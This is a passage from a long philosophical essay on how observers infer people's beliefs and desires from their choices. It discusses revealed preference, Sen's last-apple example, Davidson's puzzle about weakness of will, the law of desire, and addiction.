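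### Whether the facts are enough

Some psychologists and philosophers think observers can usually explain behaviour without considering beliefs. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler argue that we normally explain what people do by citing the facts that count in favour of doing it. For example, a woman runs along the platform because her train is leaving, running is the way to catch it, and catching it is worth doing. Perner and Frank Esken give the example of a baker who gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven. They hold that we need to think about beliefs and desires only in unusual cases.

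The idea comes partly from research on young children. A girl puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves the toy to another box. When asked where she will look, three-year-olds consistently choose the box where the toy is now. From about age four, most children choose the box where she left it. On Perner and Roessler's account, the younger children are working out where she has good reason to look, which is where the toy is.

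Their case for adults relies on how we think about our own actions. Someone who remembers a two o'clock meeting decides whether to leave by looking at the clock, not by looking for evidence about whether she believes it is two o'clock. If we understand other people the way we decide what to do ourselves, we would look at the facts of their situation too.

Peters (2019), in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, argues that an explanation by facts is shorthand for one that includes beliefs. "Jane rang her husband because she was late for dinner" is a good explanation, but if we add "but she didn't believe she was late", it no longer explains why she rang. He concludes that we were already attributing to Jane the belief that she was late.

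Peters also cites the psychologist Bertram Malle, who collected over 6,000 explanations of behaviour from more than 700 people. About 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own actions, and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's, gave what Malle classifies as the agent's beliefs or desires. But Malle counts "because she was late" as a belief, and explanations like this, with no word such as "thought" or "wanted", were more common than those with one. So the figures support Peters only if his test works.

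The test shows that the explanation can't be true unless Jane believed she was late. It doesn't clearly show that whoever gives the explanation has thought about her belief, even implicitly. "The toast burned because I left it in too long, but the toaster had no power" is odd in the same way, and hardly anyone who explains burnt toast is thinking about the electricity supply. Peters may still be right about what adults do, but the oddness of a sentence isn't enough to establish it.

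Some evidence supports a compromise. *Belief Neglect* reports that people selectively ignored other agents' beliefs when those beliefs weren't needed to predict behaviour, possibly because working out beliefs takes effort. TrueBelief, which is close to an explanation by facts alone, also did fairly well on desires in the food-truck experiment.

Mistaken agents are harder to explain on Perner and Roessler's account. No fact about the library gives Harold a good reason to go there for a book on a Sunday, so an observer who considers only facts will at least notice that the trip looks pointless. The woman who prefers the near café but wrongly thinks it is shut is a more serious problem. Both cafés are open, so her walk to the far one looks entirely sensible on the facts. The observer will conclude that she prefers the far café, and nothing will prompt him to reconsider.

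Perner and Roessler allow for such cases, saying that from about the age of four we can also consider what would be a good reason from the agent's perspective. It looks to her as if the near café is shut, and if it were, there would be good reason to go to the far one. They deny that this already involves attributing a belief. They may be right, but the observer now has to track how she takes the café to be, separately from how it is, and estimate how likely she is to take it that way. This record has the same function as b in the formula. So facts alone are enough only when the agent knows them, and an observer who wants to be right about her desires has to consider whether she does.

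Peters's test also applies to desires, since it is just as odd to say "she is working seven days a week to make more money, but she doesn't want more money." Perner and Roessler suggest that young children may understand wanting something as its being desirable or needed. deAlwis, in *SSPP 2025*, points out that children can attribute incompatible desires to different people while still failing to attribute false beliefs. If two boys each want to win the same race, it is hard to explain both desires by one set of facts about which result would be good, unless "good" means good for each boy.

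### Fixing the beliefs first

An observer who can intervene doesn't have to guess what the agent believes. The simplest method is to show her the facts. In the café case, he could put a large "open" sign on the pavement and check that she has read it. This settles only the belief he thought of. She might also think that the near café has run out of milk, or that her former boss will be there. He should also avoid recommending the café when he tells her it is open, or she may go there to be polite.

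Before offering a rat a choice between two foods in two compartments, an experimenter can make it visit both and taste the food in each. Otherwise the rat may act on an outdated idea of the food, as Balleine and Dickinson's rats did. Sampling is useful with people too, since a man who always refuses olives may dislike them or may never have tried one. The samples should be small, so that eating them doesn't devalue the food.

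An observer who can't intervene can watch how the agent searches. The student who walked round the building evidently didn't know what was parked there, and hoped for something better than the Korean truck. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't the one he hoped for. If he had stayed there instead, an observer who couldn't see the far spot could still infer that it held a truck the student liked better than the Korean one. Baker and colleagues add that if the building had a window closer to the student than the way round, their model would sometimes predict that he goes to the window first, although he can't buy lunch there. But an agent who doesn't search may be indifferent, or may be sure that he knows what is there.

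The agent's reaction to the outcome can also help. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018), participants saw people's emotional reactions to events and, in every condition, could work out what those people had wanted. So the observer could wait until the woman has bought her coffee and then mention that the near café was open. If she groans and says she thought it was closed on Mondays, he learns both what she wanted and what she believed.

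## Judging from a choice which of two desires is stronger

Martin's sister is singing in a choir concert on Saturday afternoon. His football team is playing at the same time, and he goes to the match. His sister concludes that he wanted to see the match more than he wanted to hear her sing. Even if he had both desires, she may be wrong about which was stronger.

Philosophers usually define the strength of a desire by its power over action. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as standard, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it, and not on the other, when:

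- all else is equal;
- the agent believes it could satisfy each desire by a different act; and
- the agent believes it can't satisfy both.

This is a definition of motivational strength, which can differ from how intensely someone feels a desire. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman discusses a psychiatrist who is attracted to a patient. She may feel the attraction more vividly than her wish to behave properly and keep her career, although the wish motivates her more strongly. Burdman thinks that people mean several things by a strong desire, including that it keeps coming back or lasts for years. A teenager who thinks about an electric guitar several times a day wants it badly in one of these senses, whatever she does about it. Choices are mainly evidence of motivational strength and can't be expected to show how strong a desire is in the other senses.

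The definition is also comparative. A desire that is weaker than another may still be very strong, so Martin's sister can't conclude that he had little interest in the concert. The definition concerns what he is disposed to do when the three conditions hold, so his choice is good evidence only if they held on Saturday.

### Checking the conditions

If Martin thought the concert was sold out, or had forgotten about it, his going to the match is no evidence of how much he wanted to hear the choir. An option that an agent doesn't know it has can't affect its choice, however attractive the option would be. Suppose a diner orders soup without seeing the board behind her advertising a curry, which she would want much more. Before inferring that she prefers soup, an observer can point out the board, or look for signs that she had already considered the curry, such as her asking how hot it is.

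Martin must also have believed that he couldn't do both. If the choir is repeating the concert on Sunday, he may have gone to the match first because he had no other chance to see it. People also sometimes do the less attractive thing first to get it over with, like a child who eats her sprouts before her potatoes. The observer needs to know what Martin would have done if Saturday had been his only chance to hear the choir.

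The remaining condition, that all else is equal, is the hardest to check because it covers so much. One option may be more likely to work, may serve additional desires or may take less effort. The agent may also be tired or in a bad mood.

### Odds, sums and effort

Nadia wants a job in Paris twice as much as a similar job in Lyon, so we can give these desires strengths of 2 and 1. She has time to finish only one application. She thinks she has a 0.3 chance of getting the Paris job and a 0.9 chance of getting the Lyon job. Decision theorists usually assume that a rational agent multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. The Paris application is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the Lyon application is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she applies for the Lyon job. An observer who ignores the odds will wrongly conclude that she wants the Lyon job more.

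The observer can conclude from her application to Lyon that she wants the Paris job less than three times as much as the Lyon job, because she is three times as likely to get the Lyon job (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). If she had applied to Paris, he could have concluded that she wanted that job more than three times as much. So choosing the less likely outcome is much better evidence of a stronger desire than choosing the likelier one.

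This calculation assumes that she would be equally badly off if either application failed. It also has to use her own estimate of her chances, since an overconfident applicant might try for Paris even if she wanted the two jobs equally. A simpler test would be to see which job she accepts if she is offered both.

An act can also serve more than one desire. On Friday, Nadia can stay at home and finish a novel, which she wants with a strength of 5. Or she can go to a party where she will see an old friend and hear a band, each of which she wants with a strength of 3. If the strengths add up, the party is worth 6, and she goes. An observer who knows about the friend but not the band will wrongly conclude that she wanted to see her friend more than to finish the novel.

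Adding strengths like this doesn't always work. If the band is so loud that she can't talk to her friend, the party may be worth less than 6 to her. If she enjoys music only in company, it may be worth more. The observer can avoid this problem by finding out what she would do if the band cancelled, because the choice would then be between the friend and the novel.

*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a political example of the same mistake. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may have no wish to change the government. He may simply think it dangerous not to join.

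Differences in effort can also make a choice misleading about which desire is stronger. Suppose a reader wants one book with a strength of 4 and another with a strength of 3. The first is in a library across town, and her desire to avoid the journey has a strength of 2. The second is on her shelf. She reads the second, because 4 − 2 is less than 3. But if Martin had to travel further to the match, pay more and sit in the rain, his sister would have better grounds for her conclusion, since these differences all favoured the concert.

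Choices are harder to interpret when they depend on the agent's mood or alertness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child to do well. He may be more inclined to help her when he is cheerful or wide awake than when he is gloomy or sleepy, but it seems unlikely that he cares less about her whenever he is sleepy. This is a problem for the view that the strength of a desire is just an inclination to act on it.

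A defender of the definition can reply that all else isn't equal when the agent is sleepy. This reply works well if he is choosing between reading Cecilia a story and going to bed, because tiredness strengthens his desire for sleep. It works less well if his mood weakens his inclination to help her without strengthening any rival desire. The defender then has to say which of the agent's moods counts for the comparison, and the definition doesn't settle that. An observer can at least compare his choices between the same two options on several days and give more weight to a ranking that stays the same when his mood changes.

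### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that started from what people buy and made no use of utility. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first.

This is useful only if her choices are consistent. The weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she ever chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available.

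Suppose apples cost £1 each and pears £2. She spends £10 on two apples and four pears, although four apples and two pears would have cost only £8. The next week the prices are swapped. She now spends £10 on four apples and two pears, although last week's basket would have cost only £8. Each week she turns down an affordable basket that she buys in the other week, so she breaks the axiom.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives a simpler example. Someone chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies after learning that crème caramel is also available.

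An interpreter who finds a breach can conclude that no fixed, strict ranking of the options, as he has described them, lies behind both choices, but he can't tell why from the breach alone. The diner may have wanted pie yesterday and be tired of it today, or she may have misread the menu. She may also have learned something from the extra option, as in an example that goes back to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses chicken over steak, but switches to steak when he sees that the menu also has frog's legs, because he thinks a kitchen that serves them can probably be trusted to cook a steak well.

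Alternatively, she may be indifferent between the two desserts and pick either. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) describes a way to check. In its example, a woman drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are available each day. Her flatmate knows that she would have made the same choice each day even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted and she had to look for it. An indifferent person would have taken the other drink to save herself the trouble.

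Someone's choices can obey the axiom without showing which desire is stronger. If Nadia faces the same odds every year and always applies to Lyon, her choices are consistent, but they don't show that she wants the Lyon job more. The axiom also can't be used to test a single choice, because it takes at least two choices to break it. And it allows someone offered two options at a time to choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Economists use a stronger axiom to rule that out.

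### The last apple

Amartya Sen describes a guest at a dinner table who would like an apple. Only one is left in the basket, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

When she can only take nothing or take the first apple, she takes nothing. When the other apple is available as well, she takes the first. Her choices follow the same pattern as those of the person with the brownies and break the weak axiom, but her behaviour isn't confused. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

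The inconsistency disappears if we describe the options as she sees them. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving another. She most prefers to take an apple and leave another, then to take nothing, then to take the last apple. This ranking explains both choices.

An observer can also learn more about her desires from the two choices together than from either one alone. She might decline the last apple because she is full, but when she takes one of two, we learn that she does want an apple. If her appetite is the same in both cases, we can conclude that her desire to be polite is stronger than her desire for the apple.

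*Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) distinguishes an object from the way the chooser thinks of it, because the same choice can come from different desires. For example, one person may see a red triangle as a triangle, while another sees it as a red object. If both choose it over a blue square, an observer who doesn't know how they see it can't tell whether they wanted the colour or the shape. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

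### How far redescription can go

But the same remedy would make any choices consistent. We can say that brownies on a menu with crème caramel are a different option from brownies on a menu without it. If a conflict remains, we can add the date and time to every description. Nobody then faces the same option twice, so no two choices can conflict. The weak axiom would rule out nothing, just as a theory of Josephine's trip upstairs would rule out nothing if we could give her any belief we liked.

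The description of a choice has to match what the agent believes or notices. If the guest thinks there are more apples under a napkin, describing her choice as declining the last apple doesn't help us infer her desires.

A second limit is that a new description should help to predict other choices. If the guest minds taking the last apple, she will probably leave the last biscuit too, and she may take the apple once her host brings in another bowl. Someone who says that the brownies became a different option when crème caramel appeared has only restated the choice, unless his description also predicts other choices.

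John Broome has proposed a third limit, that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care about taking the last apple, but it is hard to see why anyone should care whether a brownie appears on a menu with crème caramel. Like Sehon's principle that agents have goals of some value, this limit is better as a presumption than as a rule. It matters less in practice than the second limit.

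Sometimes the interpreter should revise the belief he attributes and keep his description of the options. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) considers someone who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. It is much more plausible that she wants the money and wrongly believes the other side is due than that she has a taste for betting on changes. This explanation also helps to explain what she does elsewhere.

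### Whether choices can replace preferences

Daniel Hausman thinks economists should stop talking about revealed preference altogether. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argues that they have confused a demand to avoid mentioning subjective states with a reasonable concern for testing their theories.

His main argument is that we can infer an agent's preferences from their choices only if we know what the agent believes. In the café case, a woman who prefers the far café and one who prefers the near café but thinks it is shut would both walk to the far one. An economist can leave beliefs out if the agents know all the relevant facts, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes this as unusual.

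A further problem is that game theory deals with preferences between outcomes that a player can't choose between. Suppose a woman can either pick a film herself or let her brother pick, and she knows he will consider only a comedy and a horror film. Whether she lets him pick depends on how much she would like each and which she expects him to choose. If preferences were just choices, she would have no preference between the comedy and the horror film, since that choice is his.

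Defenders of revealed preference can say that she would choose the comedy if the decision were hers, but this is a claim about what she would do if she believed she had the choice, so it still depends on her beliefs. Hausman also thinks that preferences would explain very little if they were confined to the options in front of a person. Saying that she chose something because she preferred it would then mean only that she chose it.

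Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists have to consider beliefs, but only when they describe the options. The woman who thinks the near café is shut sees her options as going to the far café or going without coffee. Her walk to the far café therefore reveals nothing about how she ranks the near one, and economists can still treat a preference as a pattern of choices.

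This answers the objection, but it means that the two women make different choices even though anyone watching sees them do the same thing. To find out which choice each of them made, the observer has to know what she believed, and working that out may require assumptions about what she wanted. Thoma can reply that economists needn't explain how they find out what people believe. That is reasonable for economists, but it doesn't help an observer who has to infer both beliefs and desires.

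Thoma's positive argument is that science gains by ignoring the mental causes of choice. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation and calculation, and psychologists disagree about how people choose. A model of choices can fit all of them, and it has also worked for rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably different from ours. Someone who wants to predict how much tea a town will buy may not need to know why anyone buys it.

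She also doubts that people have mental preferences between fully described options. To make her own choices consistent, her flatmate would have to include in each option such details as how nervous she is, how good the coffee is and whether there is enough milk. She may never have formed an attitude to such a detailed option. She has simpler desires, such as wanting the taste of coffee and wanting to stay calm before a meeting.

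Critics object that if preferring coffee just means choosing it, the preference can't explain the choice. Thoma agrees, and says that simpler desires explain it. A pattern of choices helps us identify those desires. If someone drinks coffee on most mornings but tea before an important meeting, that suggests that on meeting days they care more about staying calm than about the taste of coffee.

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) rejects attempts to revive the view that preferences are patterns in choice behaviour. In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman (2016) argues that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even if we knew the agent's beliefs, because beliefs and preferences are not sufficient for choice. A related question is whether people always do what they most want.

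Thoma's reading seems reasonable for predicting what people or pigeons will choose. But Martin's sister already knows that he chose the match, and she wants to know which of his desires was stronger. On both Thoma's account and Hausman's, his choice can be evidence that his desire for the match was stronger, but choosing it isn't the same as desiring it more.

### A checklist

To compare two desires from one choice, an observer should ask:

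1. Did the agent know about both options and think it could take either?
2. Did it think that satisfying one desire meant giving up the other?
3. How likely did it think each option was to succeed?
4. Did either option serve other desires, or take more effort?
5. Was the agent tired, upset or otherwise in a state that might have affected the choice?

If the other differences between the options favoured the one the agent rejected, the choice is strong evidence that the desire it acted on was the stronger one. If they favoured the option it chose, they may explain the choice even if the two desires were equally strong.

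With repeated choices, the observer can also:

1. Change one thing at a time, for example by making the odds equal, moving the easier option further away, or removing a second attraction.
2. Make the chosen option slightly less convenient, to see whether the agent was indifferent.
3. When the agent switches, look for a change in what it wants or believes, or for a feature of the options that the description left out.
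4. Keep a new description only if the agent could have noticed the difference and the description correctly predicts some other choice.

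## Whether people always do what they most want

Martin's sister concluded from his afternoon at the football that he wanted to see the match more than he wanted to hear her sing. Even if she has checked what he knew, how far he had to travel and what else the match had to offer, her conclusion depends on what philosophers call the law of desire, the claim that an agent who acts intentionally does what it most wants to do among the things it believes it can do. If people sometimes act on the weaker of two desires, Martin may have gone to the match even though his desire to hear her sing was stronger.

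People often do things they think they shouldn't, and say afterwards that they really wanted to do something else. This is an obvious reason to doubt the law that people always do what they most want.

### Davidson's puzzle

In a 1970 essay, Davidson describes a man who has just settled in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong and one night without brushing won't hurt them, while getting up may spoil his sleep. He thinks it would be better, all things considered, to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth. This is weakness of will, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. The act needn't be wicked or even pleasant. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* points out that Davidson's puzzle is about action, not ethics.

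Davidson found three claims plausible:

- P1: someone who wants to do a more than b, and thinks he is free to do either, will do a if he intentionally does one of them.
- P2: someone who judges that a would be better than b wants to do a more than b.
- P3: people sometimes show weakness of will.

P1 is his version of the law of desire. The three claims seem inconsistent. The man judges that staying in bed would be better, so by P2 he wants to stay in bed more than he wants to brush his teeth. P1 then implies that he will stay in bed if he intentionally does either, but he intentionally brushes his teeth.

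One way out is to deny P3, as R. M. Hare did. He held that if someone sincerely agrees that he ought to do something, he also tells himself to do it, and that nobody can sincerely tell himself to do something and then not do it when he can. So a person who seems weak-willed either can't help what he does or is only stating other people's standards, which he doesn't sincerely hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) responds with an example from J. L. Austin. Austin is dining at his college, where the ice-cream pudding has one segment for each diner, and he takes two. He doesn't snatch them or lose control, and he may well believe that he shouldn't have the second. Hare's two explanations fit some cases, but it is hard to believe that they fit all.

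Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two judgments. The conditional judgment is that, given everything I have considered, it would be better to stay in bed. The unconditional judgment is just that it would be better to stay in bed. Someone can accept the first without accepting the second, much as he can agree that the clouds make rain likely without concluding that it will rain. P2 is about unconditional judgments, but the weak-willed man judges only conditionally that staying in bed is better. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson also thought that by getting up the man accepts the unconditional judgment that brushing his teeth is better. That judgment is why he wants to brush them more, and he is irrational because it conflicts with his conditional one.

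Critics such as David Pears and Michael Bratman think people can act against their unconditional judgments too. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) makes the related complaint that Davidson has only rephrased the problem of akrasia (weakness of will), and recommends rejecting P2. Rejecting P2 seems the better solution. A man can brush his teeth while thinking, without qualification, that he is being silly, and it is hard to see why he must secretly have concluded that brushing is better.

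An observer can leave this dispute open, because Davidson and the critics who reject only P2 both accept P1. On either account, the observer can infer from the man's trip to the bathroom what he most wanted to do, but not what he thought best on balance. So weakness of will is a reason not to infer people's values from their actions, but it isn't yet a counterexample to the law of desire.

### Whether the law is trivial

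A more basic objection is that the law is true only because nothing could count against it. *Dimensions of Desire* (2008), a blog post, argues that the claim that people always act on their strongest desires, given their beliefs, is either trivial or false. It is trivial if we measure the strength of desires by their eventual effect on behaviour, because "the strongest desire" then means the one the person acted on. On that measure, we couldn't know what somebody wanted until she acted. And if a small change in her situation would have changed her decision, it isn't clear that she had any stable desires beforehand.

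The objection is serious for Martin's sister because, if "he wanted to see the match more" means only that he went to the match, she has learned nothing new from his choice.

Mele answers that the strength of a desire is a causal power, which the desire can have without anyone acting on it. In an example that Burdman takes from him, lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable to try to do anything. There is still a fact about which of his desires was stronger when it struck. Similarly, one arm-wrestler can be stronger than another before they compete, and could still lose if his elbow slipped.

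Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, states the law more carefully than P1. In his version, anyone who acts intentionally does, or at least tries to do, what she is most strongly motivated to do at that moment. He includes trying because people sometimes fail. For example, Joe most wants to bounce one basketball with his left hand while tossing another in the air with his right, but he drops the second ball and keeps bouncing the first. He bounces one ball intentionally, even though that isn't what he most wanted to do. An observer should therefore ask what someone was trying to do before ranking her desires by what she did.

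Mele accepts that this law could turn out to be false. Something in the process that leads from desires to actions might be biased, so that people sometimes act on a weaker desire. So the law isn't true by definition, but this possibility also raises the question of how anyone could discover that a person had acted on a weaker desire.

### Evidence of strength apart from the act

In 1985, Irving Thalberg was sceptical about the whole idea of motivational strength. He doubted that anyone could explain what makes one desire stronger than another without appealing to what the agent ends up doing. We can measure arm-wrestlers' strength by how much each of them lifts, without looking at who wins the match. We need a similarly independent measure of the strength of desires to test the law that people always do what they most want.

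Randolph Clarke has suggested several indicators of a desire's strength, including how the person has acted in similar circumstances, what she talks and daydreams about, how tempted she feels, and whether she is disappointed to learn that she can't do something. He used them to argue that people could act against their strongest desire. In Mele's version of his example, Abe has turned down a trip to the beach with friends to work in his garden. He daydreams about the beach as he works. When a neighbour drops by, Abe tells her that he is more strongly motivated to leave for the beach than to carry on gardening, and has been all along. He then gardens for another hour.

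Mele doesn't think this evidence is good enough. Abe would feel tempted and daydream about the beach even if his desire to go were slightly weaker than his desire to stay. Abe's report would settle the matter only if he were a reliable judge of how strong his desires are, and nobody can directly observe the causal power of their own desires. Mele cites a study in which Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked people about their desires during everyday life. People acted on desires they rated "irresistible" only 71 per cent of the time when they made no effort to resist, and when they did try to resist, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

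Chandra Sripada proposes a more dramatic exception to the law. Paul is terrified of heights and once gave up his dream job because he would have had to use a glass lift. After a dozen sessions of exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, he puts on a harness and climbs down a tall building's fire escape from the roof. He may rate his distress above 80 out of 100 on the way down. Sripada thinks that Paul's strongest desire throughout is to stop, and that willpower blocks it. Mele replies that distress and motivation are different things, and that the therapy has clearly changed Paul. If we could measure his desires, we might find that his desire to take the next step has a strength of 51 and his desire not to take it a strength of 49. His distress doesn't show that the desire not to take it is stronger.

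Philosophers also disagree about ordinary self-control. Fred is holding a biscuit and wants to eat it more than he wants to do anything else. He tells himself to stop and doesn't eat it. Mele thinks that if self-control works here, it changes the balance of Fred's desires before he acts. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith think the change needn't come from anything Fred does, since a picture of biscuits as lumps of fat might come into his mind. On Sripada's view, the desire to eat the biscuit can remain the strongest while willpower holds it back. An observer who sees Fred put the biscuit down can't tell which view is right.

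Each of Mele's replies is reasonable, but together they mean that hardly anything would count against the law in practice, even though it isn't trivial by definition. Whenever someone seems to act on a weaker desire, a defender can say that the desires' relative strengths changed just before the act.

An observer can reduce this problem by estimating the strengths from other occasions. Suppose Martin has missed a match to attend each of his sister's last six concerts. If his desires are fairly stable, the observer can use the law to predict that he will do the same next time. If he goes to the match instead, something has probably changed, and the observer can look for it, such as the match being a cup final. If she finds nothing, and such surprises keep happening, she should doubt either that his desires are stable or that he acts on the strongest one. Like the desire to keep its rook in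 Dennett's chess example, the law is useful here because it helps her predict something she didn't already know.

### Whether one number is enough

In 2005, Joshua Gert raised a different objection to the law, which assumes that of any two competing desires, one is stronger or they are equally strong. He argued that many desires may need two values to describe their power to motivate, and that neither value is *the* strength of the desire. Roughly, one value describes how strong a rival the desire can overcome, and the other how strong a rival has to be to overcome it.

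For example, a woman gives up a week's holiday to help a neighbour move house. A few months later another neighbour asks for the same help, and she refuses because she would miss a television programme, which she wants to see far less than she wanted the holiday. If each desire has a single strength, her desire to help must have been much weaker the second time. On Gert's view, it may not have changed, because a desire that can move her to make large sacrifices may still not move her to help when she has a weak desire to do something else.

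A defender of the law can say that she liked the first neighbour more or was tired on the second occasion, and an observer should check both. But if she keeps behaving this way with the same neighbour in the same mood, two values would describe her better than one. An observer who has seen someone act on a desire over a strong rival shouldn't assume that the person will act on it over every weaker one.

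In *An Argument for the Law of Desire*, Barnes (2019) defends the law but acknowledges that it threatens human freedom, because it severely limits what else people could do given their motivation. That threat may make the law unwelcome, but it isn't evidence that the law is false.

### Kinds of strength

So far "stronger" has meant stronger in motivation. The table compares this with the other kinds of strength Burdman discusses and lists some evidence an observer might look for.

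| Kind of strength | A desire is strong in this sense if | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Felt intensity | It feels vivid or urgent | Restlessness, excitement, reports of craving |
| Evaluation | The agent thinks its object is very good | What she defends or plans when calm |
| Motivation | It strongly inclines her to act | What she chooses and how hard she tries |
| Persistence | It lasts and survives discouragement | Whether she carries on after setbacks |
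| Recurrence | It comes back often | How often she returns to the subject |

A desire can be stronger than another in one of these senses and weaker in the others. The psychiatrist feels her attraction to her patient more intensely than her wish to behave properly, but she values it less and it motivates her less. Burdman also uses himself as an example. He wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but he feels very little as he sits writing his paper, because he is confident that he will see her. If he came to think he might never see her again, he would be desperate and unable to concentrate. His belief would have changed, but his desire would presumably be just as strong. Someone watching him work quietly at his desk would also see no sign of how far he would go to reach her.

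Expectations affect cravings in a similar way. Smokers report stronger cravings when they believe they will soon be able to smoke. And some desires don't seem to feel like anything, such as the desire to cross the road to buy groceries.

Evaluation can also differ from motivation, as it did for the man with the toothbrush. Michael Stocker describes a depressed man who thinks he deserves nothing good and strongly wants bad things to happen to him. Burdman notes that some philosophers avoid such cases by defining evaluation in terms of learning, so that a strong desire is one that makes its object a powerful reward or punishment. On this definition, an agent can treat something as a reward without judging it to be good. Burdman accepts this as another kind of desire strength, but not as the kind that underlies the others.

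Persistence and recurrence matter most for standing desires, which people keep even when they aren't thinking about them. A pregnant woman who has never much liked strawberries may suddenly crave them. The craving is vivid and gets her to the shop, but it may be gone by the evening. A professional athlete's desire to win lasts through years of early mornings, strict diets and pressure. A desire can also recur without leading to action. Someone may wish many times a day that a war would end, but do nothing because she is sure that nothing she does will help.

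Burdman concludes that no kind of strength is privileged, except for particular purposes. One problem with this pluralism is that "which desire is stronger?" may have several answers. Derek Baker similarly argues in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire* that if both motivational force and felt intensity count towards strength, it can be indeterminate which of two desires is stronger.

Burdman accepts that ordinary talk about strong desires is somewhat ambiguous, but thinks this is no worse than the ambiguity in how we talk about emotions, which also involve feelings, evaluations and impulses to act. The ambiguity is still a problem for an observer who wants an overall ranking, because she would have to decide how much each kind of strength counts, and the agent's behaviour may not settle that. But she can often avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. She might ask which desire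 the agent will act on tonight, which is mainly a question about motivation, or which desire will still matter in five years, which is mainly about persistence.

### The unwilling addict

The ambiguity is hardest to avoid with addiction. Sehon describes a man who is about to inject a drug. The drug will probably make him miss work this morning and lose his job. He knows that all his interests count against taking it, except his interest in getting high right now. He feels that he can't help it, and takes the drug.

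On one reading, an addict who takes a drug most wants the drug, whatever he says. On the other, he most wants to stop, and his taking it is misleading evidence of what he wants.

Gary Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing helps explain why both readings are tempting. In an example from his 1975 essay on free agency, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but doesn't think this would be even slightly worth doing. Wanting something, in this sense, means being motivated to pursue it, and valuing it means thinking it worth having. The addict most wants the drug but most values giving it up. The distinction also makes Davidson's puzzle look less deep, since P1 is most plausible if "wants more" refers to motivation, and P2 if it refers to value.

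Research on animals suggests that they can also enjoy something without being motivated to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) on rats that had lost their reward systems, the brain circuits that release dopamine. The rats no longer fed themselves, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they made the same facial movements as healthy rats that enjoy the taste. An observer who judged only by what the rats ate would have concluded that they no longer liked sugar.

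That is liking without wanting, and addiction would be the reverse. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge reported something closer to wanting without liking in rats that had amphetamine injected into part of their reward system. The rats pressed a lever much more when they met a cue that had signalled sugar, but their faces showed no sign that they enjoyed sugar more than before. Berridge and Robinson think that drugs can make this system oversensitive, so that addicts want a drug more and more without liking it more. Facial movements are indirect evidence of pleasure, and a rat pressing a lever for sugar is very different from a man about to lose his job. But the experiments are a good reason not to assume that someone who pursues a thing desperately must enjoy it.

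If anything, they support the view that the addict wants the drug very strongly in the motivational sense. They don't show that his act is a misleading guide to what he wants. The case for that has to come from how he behaves at other times.

Sehon distinguishes between hot and cool rationality. Hot rationality is what seems sensible to someone with a strong urge when a simple action would begin to satisfy it. Cool rationality is what he would want himself to choose, judging at a time when the urge is weaker or he has no immediate way to satisfy it. Sehon compares the addict with a slightly overweight man who has given up desserts but accepts an exquisite fruit tart at a special dinner. Eating the tart is a close call even by cool rationality, so it misrepresents him very little. A woman with a genetic condition that makes her constantly ravenous is closer to the addict. She eats a bag of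 biscuits knowing she will regret it, and would have done so almost regardless of how much she had already eaten or how bad the biscuits were for her.

An observer can look for this insensitivity to reasons. A typical coffee drinker may go to some trouble for her morning cup, but she would probably cut down if she learned that it was seriously harming her. If the addict would take the drug despite almost any reason not to, his taking it is poor evidence of how he ranks the drug against his job when he is calm. He wouldn't take the drug if the urge disappeared, so the act isn't a reflex, though with long use some of his behaviour may be habit.

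But the observer shouldn't assume that a person's cool judgment always shows what he really wants. Sehon gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who has written a letter that will return his friend Jim to slavery. Huck believes this is the right thing to do and feels cleansed of sin. Then he remembers his time with Jim and tears up the letter. It would be perverse to say that he most wanted to send it. Similarly, an addict's saying that he wants to stop isn't enough. If he asks his sister to look after his money, deletes his dealer's number and turns up at a clinic, he has a desire to stop that moves him to act. If he has had hundreds of calm mornings and done none of these things, there is much less reason to think he has that desire.

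### Sampling across moods and temptations

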